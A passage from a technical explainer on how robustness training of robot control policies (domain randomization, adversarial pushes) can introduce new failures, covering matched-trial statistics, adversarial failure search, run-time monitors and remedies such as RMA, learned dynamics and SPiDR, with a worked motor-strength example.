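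5. Record contact force, joint limits, energy and time as well as reward, with a limit for each that was part of the task from the start.
6. Sort the results by condition instead of averaging over them.
7. Repeat any suspicious condition with fresh trials, and then on the physical robot if that is safe.

Varying the strictness of the robustness training helps to distinguish failures it causes from coincidences. In the motor example, the worst-case controller copes with the half-strength motor when the range is narrow but fails once the range is wide enough. The simulated car's autumn crashes also generally rose with the attack radius used in training. A failure that appears at one setting and then disappears is harder to attribute to the training.

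Reward alone is a poor guide to failure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an adversary to lower a simulated four-legged robot's reward, but the adversary never learned to make the robot fall, because a fall gave a reward of 0 while a robot that stayed up and walked badly kept collecting penalties. A success rate can also miss failures, as it did for the policy that opened the drawer but overstrained the arm's joints.

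### Four hundred matched trials

All the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer runs one ordinary and one robust policy through 400 matched trials.

| | Robust policy succeeds | Robust policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary policy succeeds** | 340 | 12 |
| **Ordinary policy fails** | 40 | 8 |

The ordinary policy succeeds in 352 trials (88%) and the robust one in 380 (95%). McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether this gap could be luck. It ignores the 348 trials where the policies agree. If the policies were equally good, each of the other 52 would be like the toss of a coin. Write $b$ and $c$ for the number of trials that only one or only the other policy wins. For 25 or more disagreements, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which applies the test to physical robots, uses

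$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|40-12|-1)^2}{52}\approx 14.0$$

A value this high would arise by luck about once in 5,000 comparisons, so robustness training clearly helped overall.

There are still 12 candidate introduced failures, which isn't alarming by itself. If the two policies failed independently, we would expect about 18 trials ($0.88\times0.05\times400$) in which only the ordinary one succeeded. But suppose the trials cover eight conditions with 50 trials each, and 11 of the 12 candidates occur with a weak motor.

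| Condition | Both succeed | Only robust | Only ordinary | Neither | Ordinary success | Robust success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor (50 trials) | 36 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 94% | 76% |
| All others (350 trials) | 304 | 38 | 1 | 7 | 87% | 98% |

The rate of candidate failures is 22% with a weak motor and 0.3% elsewhere. An even spread would put only one or two of the 12 there, so the cluster can't plausibly be luck. A difficult condition could, however, produce many disagreements in both directions, so the comparison that matters is 11 against 2. With fewer than 25 disagreements, the exact form of the test is better:

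$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}=\frac{2\,(1+13+78)}{2^{13}}\approx 0.022$$

That would be convincing if the engineer had singled out the weak motor in advance. Someone who looks through eight conditions has eight chances to find a fluke, and a simple correction multiplies the probability by eight, to 0.18. The weak motor is therefore a strong lead that needs fresh trials. If $D$ is the share of trials in which the policies disagree and $\Delta$ is the difference in their success rates, the number of new pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

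$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $D=0.26$ and $\Delta=0.18$, which gives 61 pairs.

Matching reduces the number of trials needed when the two policies tend to fail under the same conditions. *Physical AI* calculates that telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 356 independent trials per policy. For the same comparison, the formula above gives 155 matched pairs if the policies' outcomes differ in a fifth of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs for a difference of 20 percentage points, which matches the formula if outcomes differ in 30% of pairs.

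Even 57 pairs may be too many on hardware. Robot-arm studies often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method checks the evidence after every pair, so the engineer can stop early without raising the risk of a false alarm. A running score starts at 1, and each pair multiplies it by $1+\xi(r_1-r_0)$. Here $r_1$ is the result of the policy suspected of being better, $r_0$ is the result of the other, and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier pairs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test ends when the score reaches 20. With the stake fixed at 0.5, each of the 11 pairs that only the ordinary policy won would multiply the score by 1.5, and each of the 2 that only the other policy won would halve it. The final score would be $1.5^{11}\times0.5^2\approx21.6$, just above 20. The results can also be partial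 credit or smoothness scores, which separated policies sooner than pass or fail did in the paper's data.

Counting a trial as a failure when the policy exceeds a force or joint limit would change the first table. If the robust policy pressed too hard in 20 of the 340 trials that both policies completed, and the ordinary policy didn't in those 20, the number of candidate introduced failures would rise from 12 to 32.

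### Retraining alone changes some outcomes

The robust policy and the ordinary one come from separate training runs as well as different training methods. *Positive-Congruent Training* describes two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images, even with no change in training method.

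Robot policies also vary between training seeds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced policies that turned a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but often failed on the physical robot. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the seed that did best in simulation did relatively poorly on the real robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three seeds per method on the physical TOCABI humanoid, and one method, ERFI, produced erratic walking that differed from seed to seed.

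To check whether robustness training caused the new failures, an engineer can train a second ordinary policy from another seed and run it through the same 400 trials. Suppose the robustness-trained policy failed in 12 trials where the first ordinary policy succeeded, and 11 of those had a weak motor. If the second ordinary policy fails in 14 trials where the first succeeded, but only 2 of those have a weak motor, then retraining alone can explain a total of 12 new failures, but not 11 with a weak motor. Without the second ordinary policy, the engineer might have blamed robustness training for all 12.

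One robust policy still can't represent its training method, however many trials it runs. With three seeds per method, every robust policy might do worse with a weak motor than every ordinary one, but luck alone would produce such a complete split, in one direction or the other, in 1 of 10 comparisons. With five seeds per method, it would do so in 1 of 126. The engineer must also choose among seeds in the same way for both methods. The peg researchers kept the policy that did best when artificial errors were added to its commands. That is sensible for deployment, but comparing the best of several robust policies with a single ordinary one would be unfair.

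The same trained policy can score differently on different days. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which tested policies learned by imitation on a physical arm, reports one that succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and then in only 2 when retested six days later. On hardware, it makes sense to alternate the two policies being compared within a session, so that a change in lighting, battery or wear affects both. Error on recorded data is not a reliable substitute for running the robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found that four seeds of one imitation policy started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their errors on recorded data differed by only about 1%.

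### Fifty trials without a failure

Suppose a robust policy completes 50 independent trials without falling. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

Fifty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 6%. For $n$ trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, which medical researchers also use for side effects that a drug trial didn't detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The same calculation applies to introduced failures, so if 50 matched trials reveal none, they could still occur in about 6% of cases.

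Treating test runs as independent is a strong assumption, because 50 runs from the same starting pose on the same floor contain much less information than 50 runs with different poses and floors. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran three pairs on each test scene, and it warns that McNemar's test treats such repeats as independent and can make a result look too certain. It relied instead on intervals calculated by resampling whole scenes at random, keeping each scene's three repeats together.

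Running thousands of trials is practical only in simulation, and the simulator must be able to produce the failure. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks trained to imitate the physics of a four-legged robot from recordings that contained no falls. Policies trained in these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 attempts when run in them, but in all 80 attempts when the physics was calculated in the normal way. A matched comparison inside such a network would therefore have found almost no failures, whether or not robustness training had introduced them.

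Conventional simulators also miss some failures, but two of them are less likely to miss the same one. *Booster Lab* (2026) tests each humanoid policy in two additional simulators before it runs on hardware, and uses the failures to revise the training. A few hardware trials can then show whether the simulator predicts the failures that occur on the real robot. This check may be noisy, because a real starting position never quite matches the simulated one. To reduce the effect of this mismatch, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) averages the results of 20 simulated attempts that start within a 2 cm square around each real starting point.

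### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Random trials rarely find a failure that needs an unusual sequence of events, but a search can find one by using the result of each attempt to choose the next. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this *falsification*. The search looks for one starting state from which the robot breaks its specification, which is much easier than proving that no such state exists.

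Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make a four-legged ANYmal robot fall. The adversary could disturb the robot's readings, the operator's commands and the forces on the robot's body, within limits the researchers judged realistic from field experience. A penalty kept the disturbances smooth. On a simple policy with no training against pushes, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics could make it fall in the five minutes each was given.

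The search also succeeded against a policy with extensive robustness training, which had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Small errors in the readings, combined with changing commands, made the robot fall in simulation. They also destabilized the physical robot so badly that the researchers had to stop the test before it hit the floor. The errors were about as large as those the robot's own software sometimes makes on a flat floor. No single kind of disturbance was enough within the limits, but any two were, so a test that varied one kind at a time would have missed this weakness.

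The researchers then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries failed to make the retrained policy fall, even with larger errors, and the physical robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy had lost it. Across four terrain types, the average error in speed changed by less than 0.01 m/s and the average joint torque by between −1.76 and +0.42 newton-metres. Retraining therefore did little visible harm to average performance, but the averages can't show whether the new policy fell in trials that the old one had completed.

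Another of their experiments shows that retraining can fix one weakness and leave a related one. They trained a policy with pushes mainly from the front and back, and the first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against rightward ones. The initial policy had the same weakness, so retraining did not introduce it.

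When a search finds a disturbance that makes the robust policy fall, the engineer has to replay it against the ordinary policy. The failure is a candidate for one that training introduced only if the ordinary policy reliably stays up. A more direct method would be to reward the adversary only when the robust policy falls and the ordinary one doesn't. Shi and colleagues instead trained a separate adversary for each policy and measured how much force it needed to make the policy fall. The randomized policy withstood more force than the one without randomization, and the retrained policy withstood the most. That is good evidence that robustness training improved the worst case, but each policy faced different pushes, so a push that brings down only the robust policy could still exist.

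*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) extends the search from pushes to terrain, collecting terrains that cause different kinds of failure in simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. This variety is useful because Shi and colleagues' adversary usually settled on one strategy per run. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalize the adversary for every step on which it interferes, so it has to pick the moments when the robot is most vulnerable. They argue that a policy can recognize constant interference and learn to move defensively all the time, which leaves the weakness in place. If so, the pattern of disturbances in training matters as well as their size.

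None of these searches can certify a policy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness, and a search that finds none may only mean that the adversary was badly trained.

### Watching the robot at work

A run-time monitor checks the robot while it is in use and raises an alarm or changes the robot's behaviour when it detects a possible problem. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a four-legged Go2 robot with a depth camera. One network estimates the shape of the ground from the camera and how uncertain that estimate is. A second, smaller network uses this output to judge whether the camera is reliable. If it classifies the camera as unreliable, the policy ignores the camera and walks using the robot's joint and balance sensors.

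In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed 95% to 100% of the test terrain, depending on the terrain type. A version with the same training but no monitor crossed 73% to 96%. A version that had never trained to walk without the camera failed every time. Most of the protection therefore came from learning to walk without the camera. On the physical robot, the remaining failures occurred on stairs under strong motion blur, where it succeeded in 3 of 5 trials at 0.5 m/s and 2 of 5 at 1 m/s.

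Other monitors check the policy's behaviour instead of its input. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one for robot arms that checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent, and another that checks whether the task is progressing. Neither needs examples of failure for training.

Monitoring can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test, and its records can supply new conditions for the next comparison. But it records only the policy that is running, so it can't show whether an ordinary one would have succeeded. It may also show nothing unusual during a failure. In the motor example, the worst-case controller fails with a half-strength motor, which is inside its disturbance set, yet it moves smoothly towards the target throughout. A progress check might show that it will miss the deadline, but on a balancing robot such a warning may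 come too late for recovery. The engineer also needs the comparison before deployment to choose which of the two policies to run.

### Conditions nobody tested

The comparison reflects the mix of conditions in the test, which may differ from the mix in deployment. In the invented example, weak motors made up an eighth of the trials. If the robot will spend half its time with weak motors because of a low battery, the expected success rate is about 91% for the ordinary policy and 87% for the robust one, so the ordinary policy becomes the better choice. The two policies have the same expected success rate when weak motors make up 37% of use. To redo this calculation when the robot's job changes, an engineer needs the results for each condition, not just the overall rates of 88% and 95%.

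No reweighting helps with a condition that is missing from the test altogether. Suppose the trials show that a policy fails at a rate of at most $r$ in the tested conditions, and a share $q$ of its working life falls outside them. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as

$$(1-q)\,r+q$$

With $r=1\%$ and $q=5\%$, this is about 6%, and most of it comes from the untested part. More trials in the same conditions reduce only $r$. The engineer can reduce $q$ by testing more widely or by restricting where the robot may work, but estimating $q$ requires experience of the place where the robot will be used, and there may be very little of that before the first deployment.

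## Which changes to training reduce the side effects?

An engineer who finds a failure introduced by robustness training can go back to the ordinary policy, but that usually brings back the failures the training had fixed. The engineer can instead change the training, and the right change depends on what caused the new failure. A larger network helped some adversarially trained gesture classifiers, and humanoids trained with pushes became gentler when they were rewarded for yielding. Neither change would help a policy that fails because it can't identify which motor the robot has.

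### Learning the condition from recent movement

In the motor-strength example, a policy with a memory doesn't have to keep one gain for every strength from 0.5 to 4.5. Suppose it starts 1 m from the target with the compromise gain of 0.4, so its first command is −0.4. With a motor of strength 0.5, the robot moves to 0.8 m. Dividing the movement by the command gives the motor strength:

$$\hat b=\frac{x(1)-x(0)}{u(0)}=\frac{0.8-1}{-0.4}=0.5$$

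The policy can now switch to the ideal gain, $1/0.5=2$, which takes the robot to the target on the next step. The same calculation works for every motor in the range, so the introduced failure disappears and only the first step is still a compromise.

Suppose the sensor reads 0.9 m after the first step, but the robot is at 0.8 m. The estimate becomes $(0.9-1)/(-0.4)=0.25$, and the new gain is 4. Since the true strength is 0.5, each step multiplies the offset by $1-0.5\times4=-1$. The robot jumps from one side of the target to the other and never settles, even if every later reading is correct. Adaptation therefore fixes the earlier introduced failure but creates a new one, since the ordinary controller, given the same false reading at the same moment, would still bring the robot to within 3 cm of the target after five steps.

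Problems start when the error hides half of the movement. An error of 10 cm is enough with the weakest motor, but it takes 90 cm with the strongest, so the robot that most needs a new gain tolerates the least error. A constant sensor offset doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels when the policy subtracts one reading from the next.

The policy could update its estimate after every step. One more correct reading would give a strength of about 0.53, and the robot would be 5 cm from the target a step later. But by then it would have swung a metre past the target, and a balancing robot might already have fallen. A policy trained with noisy readings could instead learn to rely less on a single small movement, but it would then stay closer to the compromise gain.

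Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots, replaces the division with a neural network. As Dai and colleagues describe it, a *history encoder* compresses the robot's recent readings into a short list of numbers representing hidden conditions such as load and friction. The policy receives this list along with the current observation.

Their own policy for the TRON 1 learns to read its history in a related way. A *teacher* encoder receives facts that only the simulator knows, such as the added mass, and turns them into a list $z^t$. A *student* encoder receives only the history and produces its own list, $z^s$. Training adjusts the student to reduce

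$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z^s-z^t\|^2\right]$$

and the physical robot uses only the student.

In simulation, RMA greatly reduced the damage from wide randomization. With the same ranges that had produced the crouching TRON 1 policy and its 0% success rate, RMA completed 70% of test segments under a 15 kg load and 95% on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The result under load varied widely across the three training runs (standard deviation of 26 percentage points). The researchers altered load and friction but not the sensors, so the failure under sensor error is calculated from the motor example rather than observed in RMA.

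### Fitting the training to the robot

*System identification* estimates the robot's physical properties before training, instead of guessing a range for them. Dai and colleagues tried many values of added mass and friction in the simulator, replayed recorded actions, and kept the values that best reproduced the recorded movements. The policy they then trained for those values completed 96% of segments under the heavy load. It completed none on the slippery floor, because the search had estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

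This may be because the robot can detect the friction limit only when a foot slips. While the foot grips, it can move the same way whether the friction coefficient is 0.4 or 0.9. A policy that estimates 0.89 may then push sideways more than three times as hard as the floor's friction can support.

The researchers' own method trains a neural network to predict how the robot moves in the new condition, then uses that network as the simulator instead of relying on a few physical parameters.

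1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator with narrow ranges. At the same time, train a network that predicts the robot's next readings from the last 16 steps. A second branch predicts quantities that the robot can't measure but the reward needs, such as forward speed.
2. Run 20 different policies in the new condition and record about 30 minutes of movement.
3. Continue training the prediction network on these recordings.
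4. Continue training the policy inside the prediction network, without using the robot.

The recordings in the second step must come from many different policies. A network trained on one policy's recordings predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the ordinary simulator. In a separate simulated test, with the total held at 40,000 recorded steps, the final policy's normalized return was 0.15 with recordings from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320.

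The method also makes several predictions of each next reading and lowers the reward when they disagree, which discourages the policy from exploiting the network's mistakes. In a simulated test, success on the slippery floor fell from 93.6% to 77.6% without this penalty. Making the penalty ten times as strong reduced success to 60.4%, apparently because the policy then explored too little. Practising in stretches of 20 seconds instead of 2 reduced success to 12.6%, since prediction errors build up over time.

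The main simulated comparison used three training runs per method.

| Method | Success, 15 kg load | Speed error | Joint power | Success, friction 0.25 | Speed error | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA, wide ranges | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 134 W | 95% | 0.28 m/s | 64 W |
| System identification | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 118 W | 0% | 1.07 m/s | 454 W |
| Learned dynamics | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 88 W | 99% | 0.27 m/s | 55 W |

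Dai and colleagues conclude that RMA stayed conservative because it still had to train across the wide ranges. The results under load support this. On the slippery floor, the speed errors were almost equal and RMA's joint torque was slightly lower than the learned-dynamics policy's. The evidence there is mainly RMA's higher power and more cautious posture. The comparison also favours the other two methods because they had data from the target condition and RMA had none.

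On the physical TRON 1, the learned-dynamics policy succeeded in four of five trials under load and in all five on an oiled surface. The narrow-range policy it started from failed every trial. The researchers tested RMA and system identification only in simulation.

They report no test of the adapted policy after removing the load, when the motor example suggests problems would appear. Fitting the controller to a half-strength motor gives a gain of 2. Charging the battery returns the strength to 1, so the multiplier becomes $1-2=-1$ and the robot never settles in nominal conditions. An engineer who adapts a policy to a load should therefore test it again without the load, and perhaps keep the original policy too. Collecting the data is also risky, because the robot has to move in conditions that its current policy may not handle. The researchers name safer data collection as future work.

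### Widening the ranges only as far as needed

Danesh and colleagues start with narrow ranges and widen them in steps. They use the disagreement among value networks, which also served as their warning sign, to decide how far to widen the ranges.

On data from conditions already in training, each network learns in the usual way. Its target is $y_i=r+\gamma Q_i(s',a')$, the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. On data from a slightly wider range, the training loss also contains the term

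$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(Q_i(s,a)-y_i\right)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. This term is close to 1 when the estimate matches its target and close to 0 when it doesn't. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the estimates away from their targets on unfamiliar data. Because the networks start from different random weights, they should move in different directions and so disagree. The term doesn't compare them with each other, though, so it can't guarantee that they will.

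The researchers then run a safe default policy on the real robot (ten times for the ANYmal-D) and feed the recordings to the value networks. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the real robot differs too much from the training conditions. They then widen the range, treat the previous wider data as familiar, continue training and check again. They deploy the policy once the disagreement falls below the threshold.

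The ±3 kg payload range for the ANYmal-D came from training a four-legged robot in simulation with progressively heavier bodies. As the training range approached the target conditions, disagreement fell and the return rose with both learning algorithms tested. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a robot is outside its training range.

Low disagreement among value networks is weak evidence that a robot inside the training range will succeed. In the motor example, several networks could all predict that a gain of 0.4 will miss the deadline with a half-strength motor. A test that checks only for low disagreement would then approve the policy despite the failure that robustness training introduced.

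The paper describes the threshold inconsistently. In one place it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of disagreement in familiar runs, which would reject 95% of them. Elsewhere it describes a 95% limit, which makes more sense. The researchers also recalculate the threshold after widening the range, so a policy may pass partly because the test has become easier. They acknowledge that the method widens only one parameter at a time and needs representative recordings. For example, ten runs on dry concrete would not show how the robot behaves on wet tiles.

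### Random torques instead of random parameters

Better ranges can't help with an effect that the simulator's parameters are unable to produce, such as the springs that defeated the randomized policies on the simulated TOCABI. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* replaces most of the random parameters with random torques that depend on what the robot is doing:

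$$\tau_\phi(s)=\sigma_{\mathrm{lim}}\tanh\left(f_\phi(s)\right)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is a small neural network that receives the simulated state $s$, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{lim}}$ limits the result to 50 newton-metres per joint. The simulator draws new weights $\phi$ at the start of each attempt and never trains them. In one attempt the extra torque might grow as the knee bends, and in the next it might appear when a foot lands. The same network also sets a force of up to 80 newtons on the body.

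Only half of the simulated robots receive these disturbances. The others let the policy keep practising without them.

The researchers compared this method with domain randomization and with ERFI, which adds random torques that don't depend on the robot's state. All the results below come from simulation.

| Test | Domain randomization | ERFI | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-speed error, nominal conditions | 0.201 m/s | 0.145 m/s | 0.134 m/s |
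| Turning error, nominal conditions | 0.193 rad/s | 0.258 rad/s | 0.203 rad/s |
| Speed with joint springs, 0.8 m/s commanded | No progress | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Policies still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 s walks completed, randomized training ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| 20 s walks completed, ranges 10% wider | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

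The most surprising result is in the fifth row, which covers the ranges used to train the domain-randomized policy. The policy trained with state-dependent torques failed in only 6 of 2,048 attempts there, although its training had included only one of those ranges, the delay.

ERFI's poor result in the same test shows that adding torques isn't enough by itself. The researchers blame a mismatch between training, where ERFI applied random torques in only half of the simulations, and the test, which had none. But their own method also disturbs only half of the simulations, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

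On the physical TOCABI, policies from all three methods walked on the laboratory floor with similar accuracy, and domain randomization was the most accurate at turning. On the soft gym mat, every domain-randomized policy fell, while every policy trained with state-dependent torques stayed up. Training with these torques required no recordings from the robot, but it introduces a new disturbance set whose size someone has to choose. A torque limit well above 50 newton-metres could presumably make a policy as cautious as very wide parameter ranges do.

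### Giving the robust policy an undisturbed example

Xiao and colleagues wanted to make a good gait easier to find while training conditions vary, so they gave their robust policy two extra inputs: an undisturbed policy's action and the predicted next observation. Together with the current observation, these form an *imagined transition*.

The prediction becomes unreliable when something pushes the robot, because the network learned only from undisturbed walking. It therefore outputs both a prediction $\mu$ and an estimate of its own uncertainty, $\sigma$. The robust policy receives

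$$o^{r}_{t+1}=\left(1-\mathrm{norm}(\sigma)\right)\mu$$

where $\mathrm{norm}(\sigma)$ rescales the uncertainty to between 0 and 1. A confident prediction passes through almost unchanged, and a very uncertain one shrinks towards zero. This has a drawback, since zero can also be a genuine prediction, such as no sideways tilt. The policy has to learn from its other inputs which of the two it means.

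A stronger form of guidance failed. When the researchers added the undisturbed policy's action directly to the robust policy's output, learning was faster at first but broke down partway through training. The undisturbed gait seems to work better as guidance that the policy can ignore.

One reported improvement in following commands looks suspiciously large. On ground with discrete obstacles, the speed error apparently fell from 1.955 to 0.120 and the turning error from 0.220 to 0.099. Both final figures exactly match those for smooth slopes, so they may have been copied by mistake and are weak evidence of improvement.

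The researchers also applied 2,000 random pushes in simulation, which changed the robot's velocity by up to 3 m/s in each direction, compared with up to 1 m/s in training. The new policy survived over 300 more pushes than a randomized policy without the extra inputs. On a physical Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, it also followed the commanded speed more accurately, averaged over ten trials, in five situations: a flat floor, a 3 kg load, a push from behind, a disturbance to one rear leg, and grass. The training needed no data from the physical robot.

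The push test is close to the matched comparison an engineer needs, because the researchers plotted the pushes that made the robot fall under only one of the two policies. But both policies had trained with randomization. The researchers' method starts with an ordinarily trained policy, and including it in the test would have shown whether any failures introduced by randomization remained.

### Penalizing actions with uncertain results

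A limit on joint strain or collisions needs a different remedy. Domain randomization usually keeps the *average* across the simulators within the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 collisions, and a policy causes 5 in half of the simulators and 25 in the rest. The average is 15, so the policy passes, but a real robot that resembles the second half will exceed the limit.

*SPiDR* penalizes actions whose results depend strongly on the unknown physics. It makes only a few changes to ordinary domain randomization.

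1. The policy chooses action $a$ in a simulated state $s$.
2. The simulator computes the next state as usual, and also computes it under $n$ other random sets of physical parameters.
3. The algorithm measures how much these $n$ next states differ, by adding up the variance of each of their components:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\left(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\right)$$

4. It replaces the original cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a)+\lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution.
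5. A standard algorithm for learning under constraints then maximizes the reward while keeping the average total of the new cost within the budget.

In the motor example, suppose two simulators have motor strengths of 0.5 and 4.5, and the robot starts 1 m from its target. A command of −0.4 moves it to 0.8 m in one and −0.8 m in the other, a variance of 0.64. A command of −0.1 moves it to 0.95 m and 0.55 m, a variance of 0.04. The penalty therefore favours gentle commands, which are safer but slower.

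The researchers prove that the real robot's average cost stays within the budget if the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the simulators and the robot. Nobody can measure that difference without data from the robot, so the guarantee depends on a good choice of $\lambda$. The penalty is also weakest when every simulator makes the same mistake. For example, if they all leave out a spring in the joint, they can agree on the next state and all be wrong. Even so, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget in a simulated race-car test where the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics.

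The researchers tested policies on hardware, using a small race car in five trials and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in ten. Policies trained with domain randomization stayed within the limits in simulation but broke them on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within them. On the car, SPiDR also performed the task better because it drove more slowly, whereas the randomized policy often overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of performance between simulation and reality. RAMU, another robust safe method, was run with its default settings and followed commands in only about 12% of trials, falling in the rest.

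In a comparison across six simulated tasks, a policy trained on fixed physics broke the safety limits in all six, and so did the domain-randomized policy. Randomization therefore left an existing failure in place rather than introducing a new one, and SPiDR fixed that failure.

The guarantee covers the average cost, not every attempt. In the drawer test by Chen and colleagues, SPiDR still exceeded the joint budget in 16% of attempts. That benchmark shares an author with SPiDR, so it is not a fully independent check. SPiDR can also avoid actions that would be safe on the real robot, because the simulators give different results for them.

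### What the hardware tests compared

| Remedy | Data needed from the target robot before use | Hardware test | Compared on hardware with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | None | None in this comparison | – |
| System identification | About 30 minutes | None in this comparison | – |
| Learned dynamics | About 30 minutes | TRON 1, 5 trials per condition | Narrow randomization |
| Gradual widening | 10 runs | ANYmal-D, 60-second trials on three floors | No other policy |
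| State-dependent torques | None | TOCABI, several training seeds | Domain randomization, ERFI |
| Imagined transitions | None | Unitree A1, 10 trials in each of five situations | Randomized policy without the extra inputs |
| SPiDR | None | Race car, 5 trials; Go1, 10 trials | Domain randomization; RAMU on the Go1 |

None of these hardware tests included a policy trained without a robustness intervention, so they could not rule out that some failures introduced by the interventions remained. They show that one kind of robust policy did better than another, which is still useful to an engineer who has already decided to randomize.

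After applying a remedy, the engineer also has to repeat the matched comparison and add conditions that the remedy makes risky. For example, the adaptive motor controller would pass every test of motor strength from 0.5 to 4.5, and its new weakness would appear only if someone also tested it with a reading that was wrong by 10 cm.
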